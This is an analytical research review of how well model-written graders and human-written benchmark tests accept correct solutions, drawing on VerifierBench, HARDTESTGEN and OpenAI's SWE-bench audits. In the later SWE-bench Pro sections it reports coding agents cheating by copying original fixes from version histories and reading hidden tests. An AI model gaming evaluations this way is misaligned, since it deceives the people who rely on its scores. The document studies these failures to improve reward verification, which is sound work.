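A high rate of rejecting attacks is weak evidence that a grader is good, because a grader that rejects every solution also blocks every attack. On state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders rejected every attack but accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. On code tasks, 17 of the 19 models wrote graders that let no attacks through, and those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

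A model's acceptance rate alone doesn't show how strict its graders are, because some valid solutions went without a pass when the grader gave no verdict. This was rare for GPT-6 Astra, whose graders explicitly failed 545 of the 554 valid solutions they didn't accept. DeepSeek V4 Pro's graders explicitly failed 325 of 569, and the rest were crashes, timeouts and other missing verdicts.

### Most wrong rejections come from all-reject graders

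An acceptance rate of 67% means roughly that a third of the graders reject every valid solution, rather than that all the graders reject some. For the nine models where Yin and colleagues had task-by-task verdicts, these all-reject graders produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's wrong rejections.

The same was true in a separate batch, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote all 222 graders four times, using two harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. Each time, 68 to 75 of the graders were all-reject, and these produced 93.3–95.5% of the wrong rejections.

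All-reject graders also explain much of the gap between the two headline rates, because each one scores 100% on rejecting invalid solutions. Without them, the remaining graders in the four runs accepted 97–98% of valid solutions and rejected 89–92% of invalid ones (calculated from the published averages). Excluding the worst failures of one kind inevitably makes the remaining graders look better, but it also reverses the order of the two rates. For GPT-6 Astra, at least, the over-strictness comes from the roughly one-third of graders that reject everything, while the others are, if anything, slightly too lenient.

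For training, the partly accepting graders matter more, because they can steer a model. In the same four runs, this is how the 222 graders treated the valid solutions:

| Run | Passed none | Passed some | Passed all | Passed some, as a share of those that passed any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, low effort | 76 | 23 | 123 | 23 of 146 (16%) |
| Pi, high effort | 71 | 16 | 135 | 16 of 151 (11%) |
| Claude Code, low effort | 69 | 22 | 131 | 22 of 153 (14%) |
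| Claude Code, high effort | 71 | 19 | 132 | 19 of 151 (13%) |

If a developer discarded every grader that passes no valid solution, 11–16% of the remaining graders would still fail at least one valid solution. The average acceptance rates imply that these partly accepting graders passed about 83% of the valid solutions they graded.

These figures probably understate the problem, because the valid cases for a task resemble each other. For example, the four valid patches for Django-11734 are one repair and surface variants of it. The grader that banned edits to `__init__.py` rejected all four, so it counts as all-reject. Yet it passed a test patch, written by the grader's author, that edits a different file. In training, some attempts would presumably edit one file and some the other, so this grader could well have accepted some correct solutions and rejected others, which would have made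 it harmful. A grader that passed all seven valid cases may also reject an eighth valid solution that nobody included. More varied test cases would probably move graders from both outer columns of the table into the middle one.

In the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted alternative implementations and paths less often than reference solutions, but changes in formatting made almost no difference. They passed 154 of the 222 reference solutions (69%), 573 of the 840 cosmetic variants (68%) and 285 of the 504 alternatives (57%). The gap between reference solutions and alternatives was wider for GPT-6 Astra than for any other model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's graders accepted alternatives more often (58%) than reference solutions (53%). Some tasks have more alternatives than others, so the percentages cover slightly different mixes of tasks, and differences of a few points don't mean much.

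### The same model in a different harness

How strict a model's graders are depends heavily on the harness, the software the model works in. GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted 56.8% of valid solutions when it worked in Pi, 49.0% in Claude Code, a little over 38% in two other harnesses and 32.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Across these harnesses, they rejected between 93.9% and 97.4% of invalid solutions. Codex lowered the scores of all five models that Yin and colleagues tried in it. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest of all 36 combinations of model and harness. Its graders' acceptance of valid solutions rose from 67.7% to 75.8%, and their rejection of invalid ones rose from 86.3% to 90.4%.

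A shopping task shows one way this can happen. The customer has ordered the wrong earbuds and wants to exchange them. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the environment, recorded the resulting state of the database and had its grader compare solutions with that. In Pi, its shell commands failed, so it wrote down what it thought the exchange would look like without managing to run it. The first grader passed all nine valid solutions and the second failed all nine. The second rejected them because it had no usable result to compare them with, not because it was meant to be stricter.

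The harnesses didn't all run with the same settings, though. The surviving records for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code show high reasoning effort, while those for Pi show reasoning off wherever they include that setting. The improvement may have come from the reasoning.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-6 Astra, however. In the four-run batch, raising effort from low to high changed its score by +0.5 in Pi and −1.3 in Claude Code. Its code graders got slightly better, but its state graders got worse. On tool calls in Pi, high effort added 63 correct acceptances and 128 wrong ones, and corrected only three of the wrong acceptances made at low effort. The limit of 20 executions in the task environment may have hurt the high-effort runs, since the model hit it on 77 of 127 state and code tasks in Pi, compared with 4 at low effort.

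Apart from this batch, Yin and colleagues had each combination of model and harness write its graders only once, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary if the graders were written again. They ran the state and code graders three times and used the median round, but they didn't have the graders rewritten between runs. As a rough check, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate stayed between 64.0% and 68.0% across six sets of graders in Pi and Claude Code. A difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 35% and 67% is very unlikely to be.

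### What changes when the author sees a solution

The main obstacle to applying these rates to training data is that many synthesis pipelines give the model a reference solution when it writes the grader, and VerifierBench doesn't. A model with a working solution can run its grader on that solution and notice if the grader rejects it, so these pipelines should produce far fewer all-reject graders than VerifierBench. They may also produce more graders that accept only some correct solutions, because the model can overfit the grader to the reference. VerifierBench can't measure the size of either effect.

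A simpler experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gives some idea of how useful it is to check that a grader accepts the reference solution. They used HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python functions, each with a description and a thorough test suite. They collected 2,464 attempts at the functions by two Qwen2.5 models, of which 1,560 passed the thorough suite and 904 failed. Then they had models write test suites from the descriptions alone, in one go and without reasoning first, and ran the attempts through the new suites.

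The suites written by four Qwen2.5 models accepted 19–42% of the correct attempts and rejected 94–98% of the wrong ones. Those written by two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 36% and 44% of the correct attempts. A second set of 378 problems gave similar results for the Qwen models. The same models did much better when Chen and colleagues showed them an attempt and asked whether it was correct, so they understood the functions well enough.

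Wrong arithmetic was the main cause. When one of the Qwen models was examined more closely, 115 of its 164 suites ran without trouble but failed the reference solution because the model had worked out an expected output incorrectly. Such errors compound, as unjustified conditions do. If each expected output has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a suite of ten tests passes a correct solution only 35% of the time. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of the tests generated for existing software failed when run, and names wrong expected values as perhaps the main reason. This is weaker evidence, since a test can also fail because it has found a real bug.

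Miscalculated outputs caused only some of the rejections. When Chen and colleagues replaced every wrong expected output with what the reference solution returns, the share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%. The suites that still rejected it, about three in ten of this model's suites, all required the function to raise an error on inputs that the description never mentions. This is an unjustified check in the strict sense.

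Their results also fall into two groups, like those of VerifierBench. Most suites failed the reference solution, and the rest wrongly rejected at most about 5% of the other correct attempts. The comparable figure for VerifierBench is 2.4–3.5%, which covers GPT-6 Astra's graders except those that rejected everything. But when Chen and colleagues ran one Qwen model's suites on correct attempts from other model families, the rate of wrong rejection rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. All the attempts in both pools were correct, so the first figure was low partly because the attempts resembled what that Qwen model would have written. HumanEval+ is also easy to grade, because the description usually determines what the function must return. When an agent produces a file or changes a database, more varied results can be correct, so a grader that passes one good result has more ways to fail another.

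The effect of reasoning depended on the model. On a subset of 80 problems, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 49% of correct attempts without reasoning and 79% with it. GPT-5.1's acceptance rate fell from 39% to 32% with reasoning, a change that may be chance. The wording of the request also mattered, as four versions given to one Qwen model produced acceptance rates between 29% and 51%.

### Letting correct programs supply the answers

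Acceptance rates can be much higher when the model doesn't have to work out the expected outputs. *HARDTESTGEN* describes a pipeline in which a model writes the inputs for competition problems. The pipeline then runs up to eight human-written solutions on those inputs and keeps as expected outputs the results on which at least two solutions agree.

The evaluation of the pipeline used 1,253 problems, with ten attempts at each by three language models, and a further 800 problems with attempts by human programmers. The competition sites' official tests determined which programs were correct, so the labels don't depend on any model. The pipeline's tests accepted 92–96% of the correct programs by language models and 93% of those by humans. Tests from two older collections, TACO and CodeContests, accepted fewer, at 75–81% and 86–90%. Both collections were ready-made training sets, and the tests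 in one of them rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs.

The comparison also shows that a grader can become harder to fool without rejecting much more correct work. With only small inputs that the model wrote directly, 42% of the programs by the weakest model that passed were actually correct. Adding larger and trickier inputs raised this to 79%, and acceptance of correct programs only fell from 92.3% to 91.7%. A conference presentation of *HARDTESTGEN* says that the tests don't over-reject correct code. That is fair for most of the results, but for problems of medium difficulty, the tests failed a quarter of the correct programs by the weakest model. (It may have solved so few of these that a handful of programs decided the figure.)

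| | Yin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *HARDTESTGEN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Agent tasks: tool calls, state, code | Short Python functions | Competition programming |
| Source of the expected result | The model, which can explore the environment | The model, from the description alone | Human-written solutions |
| Source of the labels | Audited graders of the original benchmarks | An enlarged test suite | Official tests of the competition sites |
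| Valid solutions accepted | 21–70% | 19–42% (Qwen2.5), 36–44% (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8) | 92–96% |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank the designs by the last row. But the one design in which known-correct programs determine the answers does far better than the two in which the model has to come up with them, and those two have similar results. Most agent tasks don't come with eight independent human-written solutions, though. A pipeline with a single reference solution can get the expected values right in the same way, but its graders may still overfit to that solution.

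Some evaluations of model-written tests can't detect wrong rejections. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) had models write ten tests per problem and checked whether the best of several solutions passed the most tests. If two of the ten tests are wrong, a correct solution can still come first with eight passes, although a grader that requires all ten would fail it. Qwen2.5-7B's tests put the best solution first 72% of the time on the HumanEval+ problems. Chen and colleagues used the same problems with a different prompt and required a solution to pass every test. In their experiment, the model's test suites accepted 19% of the correct attempts.

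## Why the model that writes the grader does not notice

Most of these unjustified checks are easy to see in the code, and the models that wrote them could test their graders. In VerifierBench, an agent can learn how its grader behaves only through self-tests, running the draft on solutions it wrote itself, some meant to pass and some meant to fail. To find out why the self-tests missed the faults, Yin and colleagues read the generation traces, which log what an agent did while writing its grader. They read the traces for the 16 graders, from 12 tasks, whose 119 wrong rejections they had attributed to unjustified checks.

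For eight of the 16 graders, which produced 47 of the wrong rejections, the agent's own valid solutions passed, but all of them happened to satisfy the unjustified check. For the other eight, which produced 72, none of the solutions the agent meant to pass ever passed completely, and the agent submitted the grader anyway.

### Self-tests that share the grader's assumptions

Django-11734 shows how a grader can pass its author's tests and still be useless. This is the task for which GPT-6 Astra banned changes to any file called `__init__.py`. The trace goes as follows:

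1. The agent writes a grader that contains the ban. It also writes a patch that it believes fixes the bug, and this patch edits `django/db/models/sql/query.py`.
2. The first test runs go wrong for unrelated reasons. The grader has trouble starting other programs, the test patch has malformed headers, and the environment doesn't reset between runs. The agent repairs all of this.
3. The agent runs the complete grader on three patches. Its own fix passes, an incorrect patch fails and an empty patch fails.
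4. With every result as intended, the agent delivers the grader, which then fails all four valid patches in the hidden test set because they edit `fields/__init__.py`.

The agent was fairly diligent here, but its repairs only got the chosen test to run. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing.

More tests of the same sort wouldn't have helped. A grader passes a solution only if it meets all the conditions, so an extra condition can only cause more rejections. An invalid patch that edits `__init__.py` should fail, and it does so whether the ban or a real test of its behaviour rejects it. More invalid patches would therefore have failed as intended, and more valid patches to `query.py` would have passed. Only a patch that fixes the bug and also edits an `__init__.py` file exposes the ban, and an author who assumes that no legitimate fix touches such a file has no reason to write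 one.

Negative tests do find other mistakes. For the task about sending a movie recommendation, GPT-6 Astra tested its grader on a correct recommendation, a wrong one and an empty submission. The wrong one passed. GPT-6 Astra worked out that data from the first run had carried over into the second, added a reset, and got the three verdicts it expected. But its correct solution contained no import statement, so the test never triggered the grader's ban on imports, which later caused a valid solution to be rejected.

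Even agents that vary their test inputs tend to miss the variation their grader can't handle. Qwen3.7 Plus tested its DNA grader on complete calls, on an incomplete set of calls and on complete calls written as raw text. Every complete example included an optional argument, so the tests didn't reveal that the grader couldn't handle its omission. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Claude Code on the restaurant cancellations, tested a raw function call but had to guess the format. It put a JSON dictionary between the parentheses, the format its parser was written to read. The reference solution used ordinary Python arguments such as `bookingId='R123'`, and the grader rejected it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

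*Coding Triangle* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a model's measured accuracy rises when its solutions to programming problems are run on tests it wrote itself. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its measured accuracy exceeded its accuracy on the real tests by up to 40%. When the model supplied only random inputs and correct programs supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5%. Most of the inflation therefore seems to come from the expected outputs, where a model can repeat the mistake it made in its solution. Solutions still failed some tests written by the same model, so self-testing caught some errors.

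In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 successive requests from real software projects. The agents declared a request done when their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. When asked to review a finished implementation, models judged it correctly only 53% of the time. These results are about ordinary code, not graders, but they cast doubt on whether an agent would find an unjustified check just by rereading its work. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment were much better at judging code, but they reviewed single short functions.

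### Graders submitted without a passing solution

In the banking task about a credit card application, GPT-6 Astra never reached a successful test. It was working in Claude Code at low reasoning effort and had 20 executions in the task environment.

1. The agent writes its list of permitted tools and leaves out the one for looking up the customer's dispute history.
2. It writes a run that it intends as valid. This run doesn't look up the dispute history either.
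3. The grader needs to replay the run in the environment to reach a verdict. The agent has used up its executions, so the replay is unavailable and the grader returns "fail".
4. The agent acknowledges in its final response that it hasn't finished validating the grader on a valid solution, and submits it.

All the valid runs in the hidden test set looked up the dispute history, and the grader rejected them when it checked the list of tools, before replaying anything.

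The budget ran out, but a larger one probably wouldn't have exposed this fault. If the replay had worked, the self-test could well have passed, because the tool missing from the list was also missing from the test. The same is true of the other four banking graders. One omitted the same tool from both its list and its self-tests. The other three couldn't handle tool calls by the customer, and in their self-tests only the agent made calls. The three shopping graders with the incomplete list of office items may be different, since a working test on the actual order would have had to handle the headphones.

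In all eight cases the agent's final message admitted that its testing was incomplete. Anyone who read that message would have known not to trust the grader, but a pipeline that collects only the grader's code discards the warning.

### Running out of executions

Exploring the environment and testing the grader draw on the same 20 executions. GPT-6 Astra used them up far more often when it reasoned harder:

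| Harness and effort | Ran out, of 127 state and code tasks | Ran out before first writing the grader, of 32 τ²-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi, low | 4 | 0 |
| Pi, high | 77 | 30 |
| Claude Code, low | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Code, high | 98 | 20 |

The last column is more worrying. In Pi at high effort, the agent had used all its executions before it first wrote a grader for 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, so it couldn't test any version of those graders in the environment.

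It's less clear how much damage this did. High effort lowered the score on state tasks by 5.4 points in Pi and 3.6 in Claude Code, as expected if the agents were short of executions. But the number of graders that passed no valid solution barely changed in either harness. The budget also applied only while the agent was writing the grader. The finished graders had a separate budget, and the eight banking and shopping graders made all 72 of their wrong rejections without running anything in the environment.

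Sometimes the agent couldn't run its tests. In two of the traces from Pi, the shell failed because a system command was missing. One trace produced the failed earbud grader, whose checks Claude Opus 4.8 described as "reasoned, since local exec is blocked". The other produced GPT-5.6 Sol's grader for the restaurant cancellations, which accepted every valid solution although the model had never managed to test it. The Codex grader for the same task rejected every valid solution but had passed its self-tests, because they supplied only the structured data and never reached the line that tried to read the raw text as JSON.

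Allowing agents more model calls had mixed effects in *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write graders for single requirements of real software. The experiment compared limits of 30, 50 and 80 calls on 100 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 submitted more graders when the limit rose from 30 to 50, but their submitted graders became more accurate only when it rose from 50 to 80. GLM-5.3's graders improved by rejecting fewer correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 hardly benefited from a larger limit.

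### What the traces leave open

Yin and colleagues chose these 16 graders because they had failed valid solutions, and GPT-6 Astra wrote all of them, so the even split between the two patterns doesn't show how common each one is. The researchers identified the responsible checks by reading the code and didn't test whether removing a check would let the valid solutions pass. They also didn't work out which draft each self-test ran on, so a pass in the trace may belong to an earlier version of the grader.

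The traces show more about why a fault survived than about why the model made it. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra tested its Django grader on two valid patches, and both edited `query.py`, just as in Pi. These self-tests were equally narrow, but this grader didn't have the ban and accepted all four hidden patches. Showing that narrow self-tests let more faults through would require comparing the self-tests of good and bad graders across many tasks, and the review covers only the failures and a few contrasting cases.

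### Fitting the grader to the reference solution

In VerifierBench, the models that wrote the graders never saw a reference solution. When a pipeline does supply one, a grader can also become over-strict because the model may copy incidental features of the solution into its checks. Peng and colleagues, who warn of this overfitting, give the agent that writes the grader the instruction, the environment, the solution and the logs from all earlier stages. The shared logs help prevent contradictions, such as a grader that tests for a file that doesn't exist, but they also show the agent the solution's incidental features alongside the task's requirements. To counter this, Peng and colleagues prompt the agent to imagine a different correct solution before it finalises each check. They cite the risk of overfitting as a reason for this design but don't measure how often it occurs.

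Running the reference solution through the finished grader doesn't catch this fault. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a pipeline that admits a task to its training pool only if the reference solution gets a reward of 1. Like the patch to `query.py` in the Django trace, the reference is one valid solution that already satisfies the unjustified check.

Giving the job to a separate agent doesn't always solve the problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats the problem as what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a cause. If a program and its tests rest on the same misreading of the task, the program can pass even though both are wrong. A second agent can prevent this only if it doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation from its code, reasoning or tests. Even without any contact, two agents that run on the same model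 may make the same mistakes because they share training data and biases. One of the paper's research questions is whether keeping the agents apart is enough or whether they must also run on different models.

Zhong and colleagues tested directly whether models follow the reference or the requirement. In each of their 291 tasks, the agent gets one requirement, usually a sentence from the documentation, and an implementation of it. One requirement is that a function in the astronomy library Astropy must raise a particular error unless its input is empty, a string or a cosmology object. The agent is told to go by the requirement, but not whether the implementation is correct. The grader it writes must accept the correct implementation and at least one permitted alternative, and reject a version that breaks the requirement, such as one that lets numbers through.

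The four agents wrongly rejected a permitted implementation on 15–27% of the tasks when the reference was the correct implementation. However, each of these permitted implementations satisfies the requirement being checked but deliberately breaks another requirement of the same feature. A grader for the whole feature should reject it, so some of these errors come from checking more than the one requirement and wouldn't deny a fully correct solution its reward.

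A second experiment avoids this problem. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the faulty implementation instead and measured how often the graders rejected the correct one, which the agents hadn't seen:

| Model | Rejected the correct implementation: correct → faulty reference | Rejected the faulty implementation: correct → faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% → 29% | 83% → 78% |
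| Claude Opus 5 | 4% → 31% | 66% → 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% → 41% | 70% → 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% → 12% | 75% → 44% |

The requirement was the same in both conditions and only the reference changed, so the increase in the first column is due to the reference. This is stronger causal evidence than the traces can provide.

The agents also had a warning sign, because their draft graders sometimes rejected the faulty reference implementation. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the grader was wrong, and their final graders often accepted the faulty implementation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always concluded, correctly, that the implementation was wrong. But their graders also enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement, and they had little chance of noticing this without a correct implementation to run. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found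 a related effect in ordinary test writing, where tests that models generated after seeing faulty code detected fewer faults than tests generated independently.

Most pipelines try to supply a correct reference, so the rates in the faulty-reference condition don't predict theirs. Zhong and colleagues also didn't test a condition without a reference, so their results don't show whether hiding it would reduce wrong rejections overall, since a reference also helps a model catch miscalculated answers.

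## What audits of existing test suites found

SWE-bench and similar collections grade submissions with tests that programmers wrote to protect one bug fix from later changes, not to judge other ways of fixing the bug. Since 2024, several teams have counted the tasks in such collections whose tests reject correct solutions. People wrote most of the tests, so the counts show how common over-strict graders are in benchmarks and training sets that developers use, but not how often models write them.

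### The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience read 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue was and for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The highest of the three ratings was used, and a 2 or 3 counted as severe. 61.1% of the tasks were rated severe for tests that might fail valid solutions, and 38.3% for an underspecified issue. In one task, the issue reported that a library ignored one of its settings, but the test required a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

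OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and said this filter was probably overzealous. A severe rating from one of the three developers was enough to flag a test, which inflates the share flagged. If each developer had independently flagged 27% of the tests, the combined figure would also have been 61%. Developers who read the same test probably agree more often than that, so the average developer probably flagged between 27% and 61%.

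The agents' scores suggest that many of the discarded tasks were faulty. With the best open-source harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks that the developers had rated equally difficult, as they would if the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### Faults that survived the screening

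By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every problem in which a reviewer had reported a fault. A fault counted as material if the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

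The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82:

- In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests were too narrow. They enforced implementation details, like the helper function's name in pylint-4551, and failed many working solutions.
- In 26 problems (18.8%), the tests were too wide. They checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199.
- The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

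According to OpenAI's summary, 59.4% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports only 54.3%, the share with narrow or wide tests, because the miscellaneous faults in the remaining problems may not have caused the tests to reject correct solutions.

These percentages apply only to the audited problems, not to all 500. A grader that fails correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so selecting the problems that a strong model often fails also selects the faulty ones. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 (16.4%) would still be faulty and 49 (9.8%) would have narrow tests. These are lower limits, and the true figures are higher if some narrow tests happen to require what o3 writes by habit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as "relatively low", which is hard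 to reconcile with even the lower limit of 16.4%.

All 82 problems had already passed the 2024 screening. Three developers had read the tests for pylint-4551, and none can have given a severe rating, since a single one would have removed the task. The rule probably discarded many good tasks, but it still let through at least 75 with tests that were too narrow or too wide. Reviewers who compare a test with a description can easily miss an unjustified check, as the models in VerifierBench did. The 2026 reviewers had the advantage of knowing where a strong model kept failing.

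### Memorised details

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These are probably all among the 82 problems with faulty tests, which would mean the model solved more than a third of the 82. The highest possible score is therefore probably above 83.6%, which would be the limit if all 82 were impossible.

In at least one case it did so from memory, recalling the `edit_only` parameter of django-14725 from Django's release notes. To find out how much models remember about the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem. These were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, the reference solution and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model labelled how much each answer revealed, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away,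 and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited a corrected line of code and its line number when given only the problem's identifier.

These tests show that models remember parts of the benchmark, but they don't show that memory explains all 31 successes. OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning for only one of them and acknowledges that a model might also guess a name like `get_annotation`. It does report evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, because they know details that the description leaves out.

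Memorization also makes narrow tests harder to find. A model that has never seen Django's release notes will almost always fail the test for `edit_only`, which makes the problem look broken. But a model that partly remembers them will pass occasionally, so a search for faulty graders that only lists tasks no model solves will miss this one. If the task were used for training, the grader would reward the model for recalling the name, and correct solutions with a different parameter would still fail.

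### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its tasks and tests also come from the histories of software projects, so people wrote these tests too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

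An automated filter first went through all 731 public tasks, looking at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews of these followed:

- Agents built on Codex examined each flagged task in its own environment, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts. They could also look for conventions in the surrounding code that would resolve an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
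- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution, and only then used the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories:

| Category | Fault | Effect on a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Can fail |
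| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Can fail |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Can fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Passes, but so do incomplete solutions |

OpenAI had previously called overly strict tests "narrow" and underspecified prompts "wide tests". Under the new name, "underspecified prompts", the fault lies in the task description instead of the test, although the mismatch between the two is the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that called for a single space when the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

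The 30% figure is too high as a measure of over-strictness because it includes tasks whose only fault is low coverage. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and it was the engineers' most common label for another 9.4% in their own review. Without these tasks, the totals are 23.3% for the agents and 24.7% for the engineers, so the two reviews found nearly the same share of tasks that can fail correct work and differed mostly on low coverage. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes overly strict tests as the most common category in the audit. If so, they affect roughly 8% of the benchmark or more, since no other category is larger.

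These rates refer to the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They may be somewhat low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it could miss narrow tests that models pass from memory or by luck.

### Passing a broken task

Models can pass some tasks even when the tests have faults that can fail correct work. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 561 tasks without such faults, and the engineers counted only about 551. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 to 36 faulty tasks, depending on which count is used.

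A model that passed may have guessed what the tests required, or solved the task in the same way as the original programmer. Memorization probably plays a smaller part than on SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution.

Agents can also look up the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Liu and colleagues also saw this in some of their 60 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba. The agent cheated in 19 trials, usually by finding the original fix in the history, and it read the hidden tests in 13. It passed 39 of the 60 trials, compared with 30 in a second set run with the history removed and the network blocked. An agent that has read the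 tests or the original fix can satisfy any unjustified check, so cheating, like memorisation, makes over-strict tests look fair.

### Counting rejected patches

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests reject correct patches, whereas OpenAI's reviewers judged the tasks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark in May 2026 and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

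Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result. The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 attempts per benchmark, because the same tests grade every attempt at a task. If the rejections came mostly from seven of the 30 tasks, another random draw of tasks could easily have produced a rate of 12% or 40%.

The verdict also depends on a model's judgment of what is correct. Faros AI, which sells software for evaluating coding agents, gives some idea of how far such a judgment can be trusted. Its own model judge scored several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using a checklist for each task and without running any code. The judge scored 152 patches above the average passing patch although they had failed the tests. A language model then examined each case, with the test results and the official fix for comparison:

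- 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the official fix.
- 47% were near misses, such as the right repair with a broken import.
- 21% had defects that the judge should have noticed, such as placeholder code presented as finished.
- 7% made the requested change but broke something else.

So in most of these disagreements, the tests failed the patch for good reason. If Datacurve's judge was similarly lenient, the 24% figure is too high. Still, about 35 patches seem to have failed only because of their design, and these were ordinary attempts by several models, not patches written to expose a strict test. Faros AI also tried to use the disagreements to find broken tasks, but this didn't work because its judge and the tests disagreed about sound tasks too.

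People also wrote DeepSWE's graders. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as original, with graders that check observable behaviour and don't require a particular implementation. If Datacurve's figures are even roughly right, human authors can avoid most false negatives when they write tests to grade other people's solutions, which was not the original purpose of SWE-bench Pro's tests.

### An audit of training data

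Tests of the same kind also determine rewards in training. Liu and colleagues audited 21,099 tasks from the public training sets R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE.

The first check, which needed no judgment, ran each task's tests on the faulty program before and after applying the reference solution. It kept only the tasks whose tests failed before and passed after. This removed 3,238 tasks, including 1,652 whose reference solution failed the tests. A grader with this fault rejects all or nearly all correct solutions, and running the reference solution is enough to detect it.

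An agent using Qwen3.8-27B then judged the remaining 17,861 tasks. It had the issue, the tests, the reference solution and a command line, and it determined, in order, whether the reference solution fixes the issue, whether the tests check what was requested in the issue, and whether the issue states what the tests require.

To check the tests, the agent wrote two kinds of patches and ran them through the program that computes the reward in training. If a plausible but wrong patch, of the sort a solver might write from the issue alone, earned the full reward, the tests were too loose. They were over-restrictive if a patch earned nothing despite fixing the issue correctly, but differently from the reference solution. The tests for Walinuxagent-951 were over-restrictive because they required the help text to be returned as well as printed.

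| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Tests too loose | 986 (28.1%) | 1,155 (21.8%) | 3,210 (35.5%) | 5,351 (30.0%) |
| Tests over-restrictive | 282 (8.0%) | 1,227 (23.1%) | 1,634 (18.1%) | 3,143 (17.6%) |
| Tests off target | 28 (0.8%) | 642 (12.1%) | 215 (2.4%) | 885 (5.0%) |
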